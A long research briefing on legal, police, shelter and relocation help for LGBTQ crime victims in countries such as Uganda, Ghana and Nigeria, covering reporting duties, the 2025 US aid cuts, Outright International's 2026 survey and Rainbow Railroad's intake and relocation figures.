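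### What a lawyer must keep secret, and who must report

Lawyers in most legal systems must keep what a client tells them confidential. In countries with English-style law, courts generally cannot force a lawyer to reveal what a client said while seeking legal advice, even if the client admitted to a past offence. French-style systems commonly make it a crime for lawyers and doctors to disclose professional secrets. A client who asks for help with a future crime usually loses the protection. A client who brings a friend into the room may also lose it, since the friend can be made to testify. A paralegal who works under a lawyer may share the lawyer's protection, but a volunteer who works without a lawyer may have none. A client can ask whether the conversation is protected before telling the whole story.

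Uganda's Anti-Homosexuality Act, 2023 weakened these protections. Section 14 required people to report suspected homosexuality to the police and gave immunity to those who broke professional privilege to do so, according to Religion Clause (2024), a blog on law and religion. Five Constitutional Court judges unanimously struck down the section on 3 April 2024, along with three other provisions, including the ban on letting premises for homosexual purposes, according to the Uganda Judiciary's *Constitutional Court pronounces itself on the Anti-Homosexuality Act, 2023 of Uganda* (2024).

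HRAPF says that many landlords do not know about the ruling. As of July 2025 the government had not published a corrected version of the act, so anyone who looked up the text would still have found the duty to report. Specialist publications also get the law wrong. In March 2026 76 Crimes still listed ten years in prison for knowingly renting to a queer person, and Collins and Caffery still listed the same sentence for failing to report one.

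An assistant that repeats these errors could frighten a Ugandan rape victim away from a doctor who has no duty to report the victim. But the assistant should not promise that the doctor will not report, because the doctor may have read the same outdated text. The law could also change again. The Supreme Court was due to hear an appeal against the rest of the act on 31 March 2026, but the day before, activists announced that the hearing had been postponed and no new date had been set.

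Even after the end of section 14, "promotion of homosexuality" remains an offence, and many lawyers still fear that defending an LGBTQ client could bring that charge, according to 76 Crimes' *Uganda's Anti-Homosexuality Act creates barriers to justice*, which summarises an HRAPF study of the law's first two years.

Ghana may soon introduce its own duty to report. The bill that its parliament passed in May 2026, and then reopened, would require people to report prohibited acts to the police, according to an International Commission of Jurists (2026) statement urging the president to reject it. The bill includes some exemptions for lawyers, journalists and health workers. Lawyers could still represent LGBTQ clients without penalty, according to allAfrica's *Ghana Parliament Approves 'Anti-LGBTQ' Law, Awaiting President's Signature*. Neither source mentions paralegals or the volunteers who answer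 a local group's phone, and the bill would also punish "support" for LGBTQ activities with up to five years in prison.

The duty to report in Ghana's bill will probably survive the second round of debate. In July the Speaker told members that they would reconsider only three clauses and that his objections concerned sentences and sanctions, allAfrica reported. Pulse Ghana's *Bagbin assures parliament will correct errors and pass anti-LGBTQ+ bill* (2026) reports that in October he spoke more broadly of errors in last-minute amendments, so other changes are possible. Until the bill becomes law, it places no duty on a friend in whom a Ghanaian confides.

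Some countries require health workers to report assaults on children, whatever the law on homosexuality says. This duty often covers teachers and social workers too, so a 16-year-old should ask about it before giving any of them details.

### Going to the police with help

If a man is breaking down the door, no lawyer or helpline can arrive in time, and it is better for the victim to be arrested than killed. The caller only needs to tell the police that someone is attacking them, and where. A neighbour can make the same call without knowing why the attack began.

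Victims also have good reasons to report less urgent crimes. Banks, insurers and passport offices may want a police report before they replace what a thief took. Prosecutors can rarely act against a rapist without a complaint, and he may attack someone else. The danger of prosecution also varies widely. allAfrica reports that nobody in Ghana has yet been prosecuted under the colonial-era ban, so a robbery victim there may have more reason to fear being outed or made to pay a bribe than being tried. The Danish NGO's representative expected officers with some human-rights training to treat a suspect less roughly than conservative colleagues without it.

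The best way to use these differences is for someone other than the victim to find out first how the police will respond. A lawyer can ask a station how it would handle a complaint like the client's without naming the client, or can take the case to an officer who has behaved decently before. The NGO's representative knew of no LGBTQ Ugandan who had asked the police for protection without an organisation's help, but said that organisations had fairly often asked on a victim's behalf. Some officers helped and others refused. HRAPF has handled only a few such requests, and usually presented them as ordinary human-rights violations, without mentioning LGBTQ rights.

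Before 2023, Ugandan LGBTQ groups had an informal working relationship with police leaders, which included training and rapid responses to emergencies. The HRAPF study found that the new law had largely destroyed this relationship. Police often arrested LGBTQ complainants instead of recording their complaints, and usually denied them bond, so they went to prison. Rella Women's Foundation, which works with lesbian, bisexual and queer women, told the Danish Immigration Service that officers who seem receptive at first often begin to threaten the complainant and ask why she does not conform. Some have asked women whether a rape meant to "correct" them had worked.

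According to allAfrica, none of the LGBTQ Ugandans whom Amnesty International interviewed would report online abuse to the police, and in the few cases where people had reported it, officers humiliated them and took no action.

Criminals know that going to the police is risky for LGBTQ victims. In January 2026 a man in Uganda beat a transgender woman he had met through a gay dating app and took her phone. He told her she was welcome to report the theft, as the police station was a short walk away. She contacted HRAPF's network instead.

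Someone who accompanies a victim can help, but may also need help, as the lawyer Ade did when police in Lagos detained him. Companions are probably safer if a colleague outside knows where they are and when to start making calls.

No organisation has published how many accompanied complaints succeed, and the Ugandan evidence consists of recollections from a few practitioners. That evidence supports taking a lawyer to report a crime that has nothing to do with the victim's private life. It gives much less support for taking one to report a robbery that happened on a date, unless the lawyer already knows the officer.

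Uganda's police force has a Professional Standards Unit that handles complaints about officers. HRAPF thinks the unit is more likely to act against junior officers than senior ones, though the complainant may suffer for complaining. The Uganda Human Rights Commission has a tribunal, but the HRAPF study found no LGBTQ case that the Commission had reported resolving. Lawsuits over LGBTQ rights can take too long to help a victim. An appeal over a minister's closure of an activists' workshop has been before the Court of Appeal since 2014.

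### Who gets a lawyer

Free legal aid covers the lawyer's time but not always bail, bus fares or rent while a client hides. HRAPF sometimes pays for emergency shelter, relocation and medical care, but other legal-aid groups may offer only advice. Funding cuts have made this help scarcer.

Even people who can pay may not find a private lawyer to take their case. HRAPF told the Danish Immigration Service that many refuse LGBTQ cases because they fear being called gay or accused of promoting homosexuality. They have some reason to be afraid. Lawyers at the civil liberties organisation have needed personal protection, their relatives have faced harassment, and crowds outside courthouses have come close to violence. One magistrate told an HRAPF lawyer that LGBTQ people deserved to die and asked why he represented "such clients".

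The state can also hinder this work without arresting anyone. HRAPF has had no operating permit since the authorities began investigating it in 2022, according to CMI, a Norwegian research institute. It still takes cases, but victims should confirm this before travelling to its office.

Distance is less of an obstacle to legal help in Uganda than in countries where every willing lawyer works in the capital. HRAPF has regional desks and paralegals, so someone in Gulu or Mbarara can have a first conversation without travelling to Kampala. Its annual paralegal meeting in December 2025 drew 62 paralegals. But paralegals cannot argue bail applications, and a detainee in a remote district may have to wait for a lawyer.

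The case files leave out everyone who never found this network, who may often be people who know nobody connected to it. HRAPF has a toll-free telephone line, but it gave advice through the line in only two cases in the second quarter of 2025, one of them about land, and in six the following quarter, according to a later HRAPF newsletter. The network recorded 56 LGBTQ cases in April 2025 alone. Most clients probably reach it through a paralegal, a friend or a local group, so an assistant that gives someone the number should also ask whether they know anybody who has used the service.

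## Surveys of local groups: which services still run

A local group can often do more for a victim than find a lawyer. It may run a hotline, pay for a hotel room or keep a few beds of its own, send someone with the victim to the hospital or police station, and know a doctor who asks no unnecessary questions. Some groups also offer counselling or a little cash for food and bus fares. Small groups rarely offer all of these services, and many have cut some since the United States froze its foreign aid in January 2025.

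### Help on the same night

Local groups are often the fastest organised help because their staff and volunteers live nearby and can decide for themselves whom to help. In March 2025, a trans woman in Kyrgyzstan lost her accommodation in the middle of the night. The Kol-Kabysh Collective gave her somewhere to stay, raised money for a hotel and transport, and began looking for a longer-term solution, according to ILGA-Europe's *Annual Review 2026 Housing* (2026). Kyrgyzstan does not criminalise same-sex relations, so the collective could probably work more openly than a group in Uganda. Even so, LGBTI shelters in Kyrgyzstan were so crowded that trans women had to use general shelters.

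Rainbow Railroad's *Insights from our Work* (2025) reports that people requested relocation abroad most often in 2024, followed by shelter and mental health support. Local groups can provide shelter and mental health support to people who cannot leave their country.

A local group may also know which police officers are safe to call, which an embassy or foreign charity is unlikely to know. In Malawi, which criminalises same-sex relations, university researchers interviewed 12 organisations and more than 150 LGBTQ people who had used their services. The organisations had trained police, nurses and pastors, and some LGBTQ Malawians now knew whom to ring in an emergency. Stark (2025), in *USAID Cuts May End the Dream of Non-Violent Future for LGBTQI+ People*, credits this work with making violence by the authorities almost unknown in Malawi's largest city. Police were still violent in the largest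 city of another African country, which had banished such groups in the 2010s. The two countries may differ in other ways, and people whom no group had helped might have described Malawi's police less favourably.

All 12 organisations depended on money from the US Agency for International Development (USAID), directly or as subcontractors.

### Why many groups stay unregistered and unlisted

The widest survey of where local LGBTQ groups exist is *The Global State of LGBTIQ Organizing* (2023) by Outright International, a New York advocacy organisation that also funds such groups. It found that groups could register openly in about 94 of 196 countries. In about 74 others, groups existed but could not register and operate freely. Outright found no groups in at least 26 countries, 19 of which had laws against same-sex intimacy or gender diversity.

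A victim in one of those 19 countries may have no local group to contact, and an assistant should say so instead of offering a plausible-sounding name. Outright may have missed some groups because they stay hidden. Its researchers interviewed 18 activists, received 71 replies to a questionnaire they sent to people in only 35 countries, and otherwise relied largely on internet searches.

Some groups never apply for registration because they expect a refusal, fear surveillance or cannot manage the paperwork. Others register without mentioning LGBTQ people, which may be why some of the Nigerian groups have "health" in their names. An AI assistant that works out which health charities quietly serve gay men should not reveal them, since a police officer could ask the same question. It is safer to name groups that describe their LGBTQ work publicly and let them refer the victim to others.

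Staying unregistered also leaves a group with less money, because most donors require registration. The group needs either a fiscal sponsor (a registered organisation that receives grants on its behalf) or one of the few funders that will pay it directly. In 2024, Rainbow Railroad started a small crisis fund that pays unregistered groups directly. The groups that are hardest for the police to find may therefore be the least able to pay for a victim's hotel room.

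Outright's total of about 100 countries includes those with no known group. It is higher than ILGA World's count of 61 states with legal barriers to such groups, partly because officials can reject a group even where no specific law bars it.

Nigeria's 2013 act bans the registration, "sustenance" and meetings of gay organisations. Uganda's 2023 act forbids organisations to "promote" or "normalise" homosexuality. Other governments target funding. Georgia now makes groups with foreign funding register as foreign agents, according to ILGA-Europe's *Annual Review 2026 Trends* (2026), and LGBTQ groups can seldom replace that funding at home. Groups can also face legal restrictions where same-sex relations are legal. Kazakhstan and Belarus have banned sharing information about "non-traditional sexual orientations", as ILGA World notes, and Russia has closed groups by court order.

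A law against promoting homosexuality can make a hotline very hard to run without banning it, because a poster or web page that gives the number could be used as evidence against the people who answer the calls. Volunteers may also stop writing down callers' details in case the police seize their records. This protects callers but makes it harder to follow up with them.

A shelter also needs a building, and a landlord who believes that letting to an LGBTQ group is a crime, as many in Uganda still do, may refuse or evict it. Neighbours can also see who comes and goes. For safety, a shelter normally keeps its address private and admits people through a hotline or another group, after someone has checked who they are. An assistant should never try to give the address. It can warn the user that the check may take some hours and ask where they could wait.

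### How the money disappeared

On 24 January 2025, President Trump froze nearly all US foreign assistance for 90 days. Groups with US grants received orders to stop work and spending immediately, and some had to turn away people who came for help. By 7 February the government had begun to end grants permanently. Outright International, which had been passing US money to smaller groups, suspended 120 grants in 42 countries, worth between $9,000 and $180,000 each, according to its *Defunding Freedom* (2025).

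The freeze became permanent for most of these groups. In March 2025 the secretary of state announced that the government had cancelled 83% of USAID's contracts, and the agency closed on 1 July (Watermark Out News, 2026). The State Department also ended the programmes of the Global Equality Fund, which it had set up with allied governments, companies and foundations in 2011. In its first decade the fund gave more than $100 million to LGBTQ organisations and human rights defenders in over 100 countries.

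In Washington Blade's *Defunding LGBTQ groups is a warning sign for democracy* (2026), Outright's director puts the total loss since January 2025 at more than $125 million, or at least 30% of yearly international funding for LGBTQ rights. Funding had already started to fall. Global Philanthropy Project's *Global Resources Report 2023-2024* (2026) records $861.5 million from governments and private donors over those two years, 5% less than in the previous two.

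Other donors are unlikely to fill the gap. Britain and the Netherlands announced severe aid cuts in 2025, and Switzerland, Belgium and France planned to follow, according to ILGA-Europe's *Retreat from development aid continues as more governments announce funding cuts* (2025). Brindaalakshmi K.'s *LGBTQ+ rights worsen in several countries following US policy changes* (2026) reports that Denmark and Germany have also been shifting their priorities.

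*Impact of the US Global Gag Rules on LGBTQI+ People Abroad* (Shaw and Sprague, 2026) describes new conditions on the remaining American money. Since 26 February 2026, any foreign organisation that takes US aid has been barred from promoting what the rules call "gender ideology" in all its work, including work that other donors pay for. The ban covers helping people to adopt a name or pronouns that match their gender identity. It does not expressly forbid sheltering a trans woman after an attack, but a group that breaks the rules can lose its grant and have to repay money, so some may turn her away out of caution. The rules also let US officials inspect a group's records and question the people it serves. A victim worried about exposure can ask a group whether it takes US money and who can see its files.

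### What 229 groups reported in 2026

The best evidence on which services still run comes from Outright International's *Breaking Point*, published on 10 September 2026. Between late February and late April, 229 LGBTQ groups in 94 countries answered Outright's survey, which was available in ten languages. Outright interviewed 24 of them in June. Of the 229 groups, 203 had lost funding since January 2025.

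Most of the published percentages describe only those 203 groups, but news reports often don't make this clear. Watermark Out News applies the budget figures to every group that responded, and GCN's headline, *90% of LGBTQ+ organisations worldwide have lost funding since January 2025* (2026), presents 203 out of 229 survey responses as a worldwide figure.

| What groups that lost funding reported | Share of the 203 | Approximate number |
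|---|---|---|
| Lost more than a quarter of their budget | 75% | 152 |
| Lost more than half of their budget | 49% | 99 |
| Can no longer respond to emergencies | 63% | 128 |
| Have cut health services, including mental healthcare | 50% | 102 |
| Have reduced or ended HIV prevention, treatment or care | 45% | 91 |
| Think closure within a year likely or very likely | 36% | 73 |
| Describe themselves as stable | 3% | 6 |

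The numbers in the last column are based on the assumption that all 203 groups answered each question. More than half of the groups said they had lost money from a US government source. Nearly three-quarters had annual budgets below $250,000, so they had little money to make up the loss.

The emergency figure matters most to crime victims because it covers violence, arrests, displacement and urgent relocation. It rises to 73% in countries with conflicts or humanitarian crises. Even if all 26 groups that kept their funding can still respond to emergencies, more than half of the whole sample cannot. Such a group may still answer the phone at night but have no money for a room, so victims need to know what help it can provide as well as whether it is open.

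John Grace, coordinator of the Uganda Minority Shelters Consortium, for example, said at the report's launch that distress calls had risen by 283% while the network had lost 60 to 70% of its financial support (Cullinan, 2026, *LGBTIQ Groups in Repressive Countries Are Worst Affected by US Funding Cuts*). On those figures, the consortium has about a tenth as much money per call as before. It can house, feed and protect about three of every ten young people who ask it for emergency relocation or protection. Grace linked the extra calls to the Anti-Homosexuality Act and to hostility around the general elections.

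In Kenya, the Mamboleo Peer Empowerment Group laid off 100 peer educators, caregivers, outreach workers and paralegals. They had responded to cases of gender-based violence and visited clients regularly, so they were the people most likely to hear about an unreported assault. According to Outright International's *Funding Our Freedom* (2025), a group in Malawi had to close one of its safe houses for lesbian, bisexual, trans and intersex women and put the residents out on the streets. Some had moved into the house because their parents or landlords had evicted them.

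IraQueer, an Iraqi advocacy group, has stopped training activists and LGBTQ organisations in safety and security. New volunteers need this training more than their predecessors did because Iraq criminalised same-sex relations in 2024. Its loss is hard for victims to notice, but volunteers who have never learned how to protect a phone or check a caller's identity can expose a victim by accident.

The cuts also affect treatment after rape. Cullinan reports that Global Black Gay Men Connect, a network of health advocates, found interrupted supplies of antiretroviral drugs, preventive HIV pills or condoms at 77% of the groups it surveyed. An HIV clinic may still be the best place to go within the 72-hour limit, but the victim should ring first if possible, and go straight to a general hospital if the clinic has run out of the drugs.

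The groups surveyed most often listed two populations among those hurt most by the cuts: trans, nonbinary and gender-diverse people (listed by 71% of groups) and lesbian, bisexual and queer women (61%). Neither can easily find help elsewhere, because women's refuges may turn away trans women and some health groups work mainly with men.

### How far to trust the figures

Outright sent the survey through its own networks and grantees, and asked similar organisations to pass it on. This probably inflates the share of groups that lost money, because Outright had to suspend 120 US-funded grants and its contacts therefore included many groups that were bound to be affected. Kaleidoscope Trust, a British charity, surveyed 43 organisations soon after the freeze, and 29 of them (about two-thirds) reported direct effects. The figure in Outright's survey a year later was 89%, though the delay may account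 for some of the difference.

The groups were also reporting their needs to a possible funder, so they may have given the most pessimistic plausible answer about their prospects. Outright made 246 grants in the year to June 2026 (Sjödin, 2026, *The Work Does Not Stop*). It also has its own financial stake. Outright International's *Funding Our Freedom* explains that it lost $10 million and is trying to raise the same amount, half of it for its own programmes. None of this makes the answers false, and the US government's decisions are on public record. But the 36% is a forecast, and nobody will know how accurate it was until spring 2027.

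Groups that had already closed, or had no staff left to fill in a questionnaire, probably did not answer. Population Connection Action's *Global LGBTQI+ Health at Risk* reports that 79 of the more than 125 groups that responded to an Outright survey in February 2025 had laid off staff or stopped work. Any that later shut for good would be missing from the 2026 results, which would therefore make the movement look healthier than it is.

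The sample also includes countries that do not criminalise same-sex relations, such as Ukraine, Ecuador and Nepal, so the 63% is not an estimate for criminalising countries, where the figure may well be worse. Outright found that the cuts were two to three times more likely to have affected groups in countries with the least impartial courts, the most discrimination, the harshest living conditions or the deepest social divisions than groups in countries at the other end of each scale. That comparison counts countries rather than groups, and Outright may have more contacts in some countries than in others. The pattern is still plausible, because groups in hostile countries can rarely get money from their own governments or local donors.

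The survey is good evidence that emergency help has shrunk in many places, but a victim cannot use it to find out whether a particular group will help.

### Contact lists more than a year old

Most lists compiled before 2025 describe groups as they were before the US funding cuts, and a list from early 2026 may already be out of date. In South Africa, the LGBTQ group AC2 closed its offices in four provinces on 1 April 2025, little more than two months after the US aid freeze, and kept a small team in Pretoria, according to MambaOnline's *Heartbreak as SA LGBTQ+ Groups Downsize Amid Trump's Funding Cuts* (2025). A victim in Mpumalanga who used a March directory after that date would have found the office closed. AC2 could announce the closures because same-sex relations are legal in South Africa, but a group in hiding might tell only its existing clients.

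An assistant should treat an old entry as a lead to check. A recent post or news report suggests that the group is still running, but silence is weak evidence that it has closed, because groups under threat often go quiet on purpose. The victim should contact the group before travelling and ask for something specific, such as a bed that night or someone to come to the hospital, since a general request for help may get only a sympathetic reply. If the group cannot help, it may know of another group that can.

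Naming several groups improves a victim's chance of finding help, though less than it might seem. Suppose each group has a 37% chance of being able to respond, the share left among the 203 groups that lost funding. The chance that no group can respond then falls from nearly two in three with one contact to about one in four with three. The real chance of failure with three contacts is probably higher, because groups in the same country often lose the same donor at the same time. Another stranger also learns about the crime with each message. It makes sense to start with the one or two groups most likely to take the case, and to have a fallback that does not depend on them, such as a hospital or a friend across town.

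## Intake figures: Rainbow Railroad and other relocation groups

Rainbow Railroad relocates very few of the people who ask it for help. In 2024 it received 13,402 requests and helped 302 people reach safer countries, according to its annual report, *Understanding the State of Global LGBTQI+ Persecution*. In 2025 requests rose by half, while the number of people it helped leave in an emergency fell by two-thirds. It supports many more people where they already live, usually by funding local groups.

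### From the online form to a plan

An applicant starts by filling in an online form with as much detail as possible. Rainbow Railroad replies by email with a link to a portal, where the applicant can follow the case and write to staff. The portal works in English, French, Spanish, Russian and Arabic, so someone who reads only Hausa or Urdu would need help from a person they trust.

To check that the case is genuine, staff then send the applicant a list of documents that could support the account, assess the danger and hold a screening interview, according to Rainbow Railroad's *Human Rights Defender Case Verification Process*. Xtra's *Refugees denied by Trump administration are trying to resettle in Canada* notes that carrying the evidence LGBTQ asylum seekers often use, such as letters from former partners and police or medical records, could endanger the applicant or out other people.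 Collecting it can also be dangerous, so before asking a former partner for a letter, an applicant can ask the caseworker whether something safer would do.

After verifying a case, staff try to agree a plan with the applicant. It may involve emergency travel abroad, cash, a move within the country, an application for government sponsorship or a referral to another organisation. For someone in danger from relatives, a move to another city may be enough, and it needs no passport. Cash usually lasts about a month and goes mostly on rent, food, healthcare and transport. Verification does not guarantee help, because some cases go into a queue until a suitable route or service becomes available.

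Applicants must get their own travel documents. Anyone without a passport should apply early, since passports take time to issue in many countries. The applicant does not have to tell the passport office why they want to leave.

Rainbow Railroad cannot relocate anyone under 18, according to its *Case Deletion Request*. A 16-year-old whose parents have thrown them out therefore needs a local group or a children's charity, and should ask whether the organisation would contact the parents.

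Rainbow Railroad keeps applicants' records indefinitely unless they ask it to delete them. It normally does so within five business days, though its *Information Notice* lists several exceptions, such as information it still needs to support someone else. It can share records with a government or organisation involved in resettling the applicant, and may disclose them if Canadian or US law requires it or if someone's life is at risk. For most victims, the more immediate danger is probably that a relative will find the form in the browser history or read the confirmation email. Victims can reduce this risk by using a new email account on a phone or computer that their family cannot check.

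### Support and relocation

Rainbow Railroad's *Our Year in Numbers* reports 20,215 requests in 2025, from more than 170 countries. This was 51% more than in 2024 and the highest number in the organisation's 20-year history.

| Region | Share of 2025 requests | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 33.4% | 6,750 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 26.2% | 5,300 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 17.3% | 3,500 |
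| Asia | 15% | 3,000 |
| Elsewhere | 8% | 1,650 |

Nine in ten of the North American requests, or about 6,000, came from the United States. Many of these people feared future persecution, while Ugandans typically wrote about dangers they already faced. Rainbow Railroad cannot resettle Americans because conditions in the US do not meet the criteria for asylum elsewhere. The US accounts for almost half of the increase in requests since 2024, but requests from the rest of the world also rose, by about a third.

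The number of people who received support rose much faster, from 5,916 in 2024 to more than 25,000 in 2025. It exceeded the number of requests for the first time, according to Rainbow Railroad's *Annual Report 2025*. Some applicants may still have gone without help, because the total includes people helped by partner groups, many of whom may never have written to Rainbow Railroad. Partners helped 4,986 of the 5,916 people supported in 2024.

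In 2024, Rainbow Railroad supported 1,647 people in Nigeria, more than in any other country, and 741 in Ghana, largely through grants to local groups. But in the same year it listed both countries among 22 from which it could not arrange travel for their own citizens.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for help | 13,402 | 20,215 |
| People supported, including by partners | 5,916 | More than 25,000 |
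| People helped to travel in an emergency | 242 | 85 |
| Arrivals through government programmes | 60 | At least 87 |
| People relocated, as a share of requests | 2.3% | About 0.9% |

The 2025 figure for government programmes covers only arrivals in Canada up to December, so the true share may be slightly higher than 0.9%. It would still be well below the 2024 share.

Emergency travel matters most to victims still in their home country. It helps people in immediate danger reach a country where they can ask for asylum, and nearly three-quarters of those who used it in 2024 were in their own country when they asked for help. Rainbow Railroad's *The Pathway Crisis* attributes the wider decline in routes to safety to new restrictions on asylum and refugee resettlement in North America and Europe. Visa changes had already closed some of the charity's trusted routes in 2024.

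Travellers with a ticket and valid papers may still be refused boarding. Rainbow Railroad recorded 20 failed journeys in 2023 and another 20 in 2024, compared with 53 in the previous five years. It accuses several large European airlines of refusing passengers whom staff suspect of planning to seek asylum, even when they meet every travel requirement. More than half of the failed journeys in 2024 involved transgender or intersex travellers. Elnar, a transgender man living in Türkiye, was refused boarding for a flight to Spain after staff looked briefly at his passport, and police escorted him out of the airport. He reached Spain on his second attempt and received asylum, according to Rainbow Railroad's *All Stories*. Many others also succeed on a later attempt.

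The country where an applicant lives can rule out travel. The 22 countries on the 2024 list include Uganda, Pakistan, Iraq, Iran, Tanzania, Malawi and Ethiopia. Many of their citizens cannot use their passports to enter any country where they could claim asylum. In 2025, more than 7,000 requests came from places where leaving safely was extremely difficult or impossible, and only eight of the 85 emergency travellers left such places.

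### Why an applicant's chance is not 3%

In mid-November 2026, when the counters on Rainbow Railroad's website were last available, they showed 87,977 requests and 2,587 relocations since 2006, or one relocation for every 34 requests. They also showed 17,547 requests since January, a pace of about 20,000 for the year, so demand seems to have levelled off near the 2025 record.

The all-time counter is slightly lower than the total from the charity's annual figures. The charity had received more than 59,000 requests by the end of 2024, and adding those from 2025 and 2026 gives nearly 97,000. The counter may be out of date, or the charity may have removed duplicates. With the larger total, the share is 2.7%.

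Neither percentage measures an individual's chance of being relocated. The requests include some from Americans, children and others whom Rainbow Railroad cannot relocate, and some that staff have not yet verified. Someone who writes twice from different email addresses might be counted as two people. Some applicants do not want to leave their country. Of the 4,622 people who named the services they wanted in the second half of 2024, 78% asked to move abroad.

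The two figures also measure slightly different things. About 15% of requests in 2024 covered a partner, a dependent or a larger family, so one request can lead to several relocations. People who moved in 2024 may also have applied years earlier, when there were far fewer requests. Comparing one year's relocations with the same year's requests can therefore make the chance of relocation look lower than it was for those who left.

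Leaving out requests from the United States raises the 2024 share from 2.3% to almost 3%, but an average still hides the differences between countries. A Jamaican with a passport may have a much better chance than 3%, since Jamaicans were among the largest groups to receive emergency travel in 2024. A Ugandan still in Uganda has almost no chance of emergency travel unless a new route opens.

The most useful figure for a victim would be the share of verified adults from their country who relocated within a year or two, but it can't be calculated from the published totals. An assistant should tell victims that relocation is unlikely, that their chances depend heavily on their country and passport, and that applying may still bring other help.

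More than 80% of applicants who gave their age in 2024 were between 18 and 35. The proportion of requests from women who are not transgender fell that year, and Rainbow Railroad suggests that poor internet access, less schooling and limits on women's freedom to travel may keep some from applying. Over half of the people the organisation supported in 2024 were transgender or gender-diverse, and a quarter were trans women.

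### How long people wait

There seems to be no published average wait between a first request and a journey. Tagg Magazine's *Why Are LGBTQ+ Refugees Often Left Behind in Relocation Efforts?*, which draws on interviews with two Rainbow Railroad leaders, says only that relocating as a refugee can take weeks, months or years.

Two of the people profiled in Rainbow Railroad's *All Stories* waited for years. Nazhyme, a transmasculine activist from Jamaica, wrote to the charity two years before he moved to the Netherlands with his family in 2024. He had to abandon his house and move between short-term rentals, with support from US non-profit organisations. Jumana, a transgender woman from Egypt, first wrote in 2019 and left in 2023. She kept moving to hide from relatives who were persecuting her. The pandemic, which closed many borders during those years, may have made her wait unusually long.

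Two cases cannot establish a typical wait, and both come from a charity that has good reason to publish success stories, so people who are still waiting or who gave up are less likely to appear. But the cases do show that even successful applicants may have to survive in their home country for years. Someone whose family has just threatened to kill them needs a place to sleep that night, whether or not they also apply for relocation.

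### The Canadian pathway

Since June 2023 Rainbow Railroad has been able to refer up to 250 LGBTQ refugees and family members a year to Canada's Government-Assisted Refugees programme, which brings refugees from abroad and pays for their first months in the country. Applicants do not need UNHCR to recognise them as refugees first, according to Rainbow Railroad's *From Pledges to Protection* (2025). This helps many people, because fewer than 5% of those who asked the charity for help in 2024 had registered with UNHCR as refugees.

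The pathway is closed to people who have not left their own country. A man robbed in Lagos cannot use it while he remains in Nigeria, though he might qualify after fleeing abroad. More than two-thirds of requests come from people in their country of citizenship, so this rule excludes most applicants. Until the government abolished it in 2011, Canada had a separate programme for some people in danger who were still in their own countries.

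Rainbow Railroad referred 144 people in 2024, the first year of full operation. Each referral takes the charity about 40 hours to prepare. Staff assess how vulnerable each person is and give priority to those at greatest risk. Other Canadian LGBTQ organisations can also nominate people.

Arrivals have lagged well behind referrals. By mid-2025 Rainbow Railroad had referred 277 people, and 57 of them had reached Canada, Xtra reports. By December, total arrivals for 2025 had risen to 87. The charity can refer up to 250 people a year, though it has sometimes described the programme as relocating that many annually, which it has not yet done.

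The government's processing times explain much of the delay. The wait for government-assisted refugees was 25 months in October 2023, according to the Government of Canada's *PACP* (2023), and 19 months in December 2025, according to its *CIMM* (2025). Figures from April 2026 in its *CIMM* (2026) range from 8 to 17 months, depending on the measure, so the wait has probably continued to fall. But these figures cover all government-assisted refugees, not only LGBTQ people, and leave out the time Rainbow Railroad needs to verify a case and prepare the application. Refugees in Africa consistently wait the longest, according to the Canadian Council for Refugees' *Processing of Refugees in Africa* (2025).

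LGBTQ refugees can also reach Canada through private sponsorship. The Rainbow Refugee Assistance Partnership, which supports Canadians who sponsor them, had brought in 335 people by 2024, and the government has renewed it until the end of 2029, according to HillNotes' *LGBTQI+ Refugees in Canada* (2025). Private sponsorship in general has been slower than the government programme, taking 38 months in October 2023.

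Government pathways can also close without warning. In 2024, 36 of the 60 people who arrived through government programmes went to the United States, which suspended refugee admissions in January 2025. Rainbow Railroad referred some of the stranded refugees to Canada, where they had to start again in a new queue. Others were held up because refugees processed by the US programme usually cannot resettle in another country until the programme releases their case. Before joining any government programme, a refugee should ask whether it would prevent them from using another.

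### What the 2026 cuts affect

In April 2026 the British and Canadian governments told Rainbow Railroad that they were reducing their support, which left a gap of about C$1 million in its budget for the year. The Canadian pathway remains open, but there is much less money for handling cases, travel and living costs while refugees wait, so someone Canada is likely to accept may get less help with rent.

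The British cut closes the charity's crisis fund for small local groups. In 2025 the fund gave C$389,773 to 33 organisations, which served more than 4,900 people, at an average of about C$80 per person. The loss is small compared with the end of US aid, but those groups that are unregistered will find the money hard to replace.

Rainbow Railroad's Canadian charity had revenue of C$10.6 million in 2025, mostly from donations, and spent C$7.4 million on programmes, according to its *Financial Statements*. Canada's immigration ministry and the British Foreign Office together provided about 13% of the revenue. The gap equals nearly a tenth of the charity's 2025 revenue, so it is more likely to reduce its services than to shut.

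Canada's agreement with the charity runs until March 2029 and is worth C$3.85 million in total, according to Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Referrals of vulnerable LGBTQI+ persons under Canada's Government-Assisted Refugees Program*. The ministry amended the agreement on 31 March 2026, just before the charity announced the cut.

Canada's immigration plan for 2027 to 2029 cuts admissions of government-assisted refugees by 1,500 a year and raises private sponsorship by 1,550. Rainbow Railroad has asked the government to double its share of referrals instead. The plan does not abolish the LGBTQ partnership, but the people referred through it may have to compete with others for fewer government-assisted places.

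### Other relocation groups and emergency funds

Most other organisations in this field help people who have already fled, or those who defend human rights. Human Rights First, Rainbow Railroad and three other groups, including Immigration Equality and ORAM (the Organization for Refuge, Asylum and Migration), published a joint report on closed US routes in June 2025 (Human Rights First, 2025). Human Rights First and Immigration Equality mainly provide lawyers for people in the US immigration system, and ORAM works with LGBTQ refugees and asylum seekers, so none of the three offers a quick way out for a victim still at home.

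Miles4Migrants' *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a charity that uses donated air miles to book flights for forced migrants. The charity can cover an expensive ticket, but the traveller still needs permission to enter the destination.

Emergency funds for human rights defenders usually aim to keep activists safe enough to continue their work, so being LGBTQ and in danger is not enough to qualify.

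| Organisation | Whom it accepts | Main help |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Railroad | LGBTQ people at risk; adults only for relocation | Travel, cash, sponsorship applications, referrals |
| ORAM | LGBTQ refugees and asylum seekers | Support in countries of refuge |
| Immigration Equality | LGBTQ people and people with HIV who need US immigration help | Legal representation |
| Miles4Migrants | Forced migrants travelling to safety | Flights |
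| Front Line Defenders | Human rights defenders only | Protection grants, emergency advice, temporary relocation |
| ProtectDefenders.eu | Human rights defenders and their organisations only | Emergency grants, temporary relocation |
| Urgent Action Fund | Women, transgender and non-binary defenders only | Rapid grants |

An assistant should check the current rules before naming any of these organisations. For example, Freedom House's Dignity for All programme used to give LGBTQ defenders emergency money with support from the Global Equality Fund, whose programmes have since ended.

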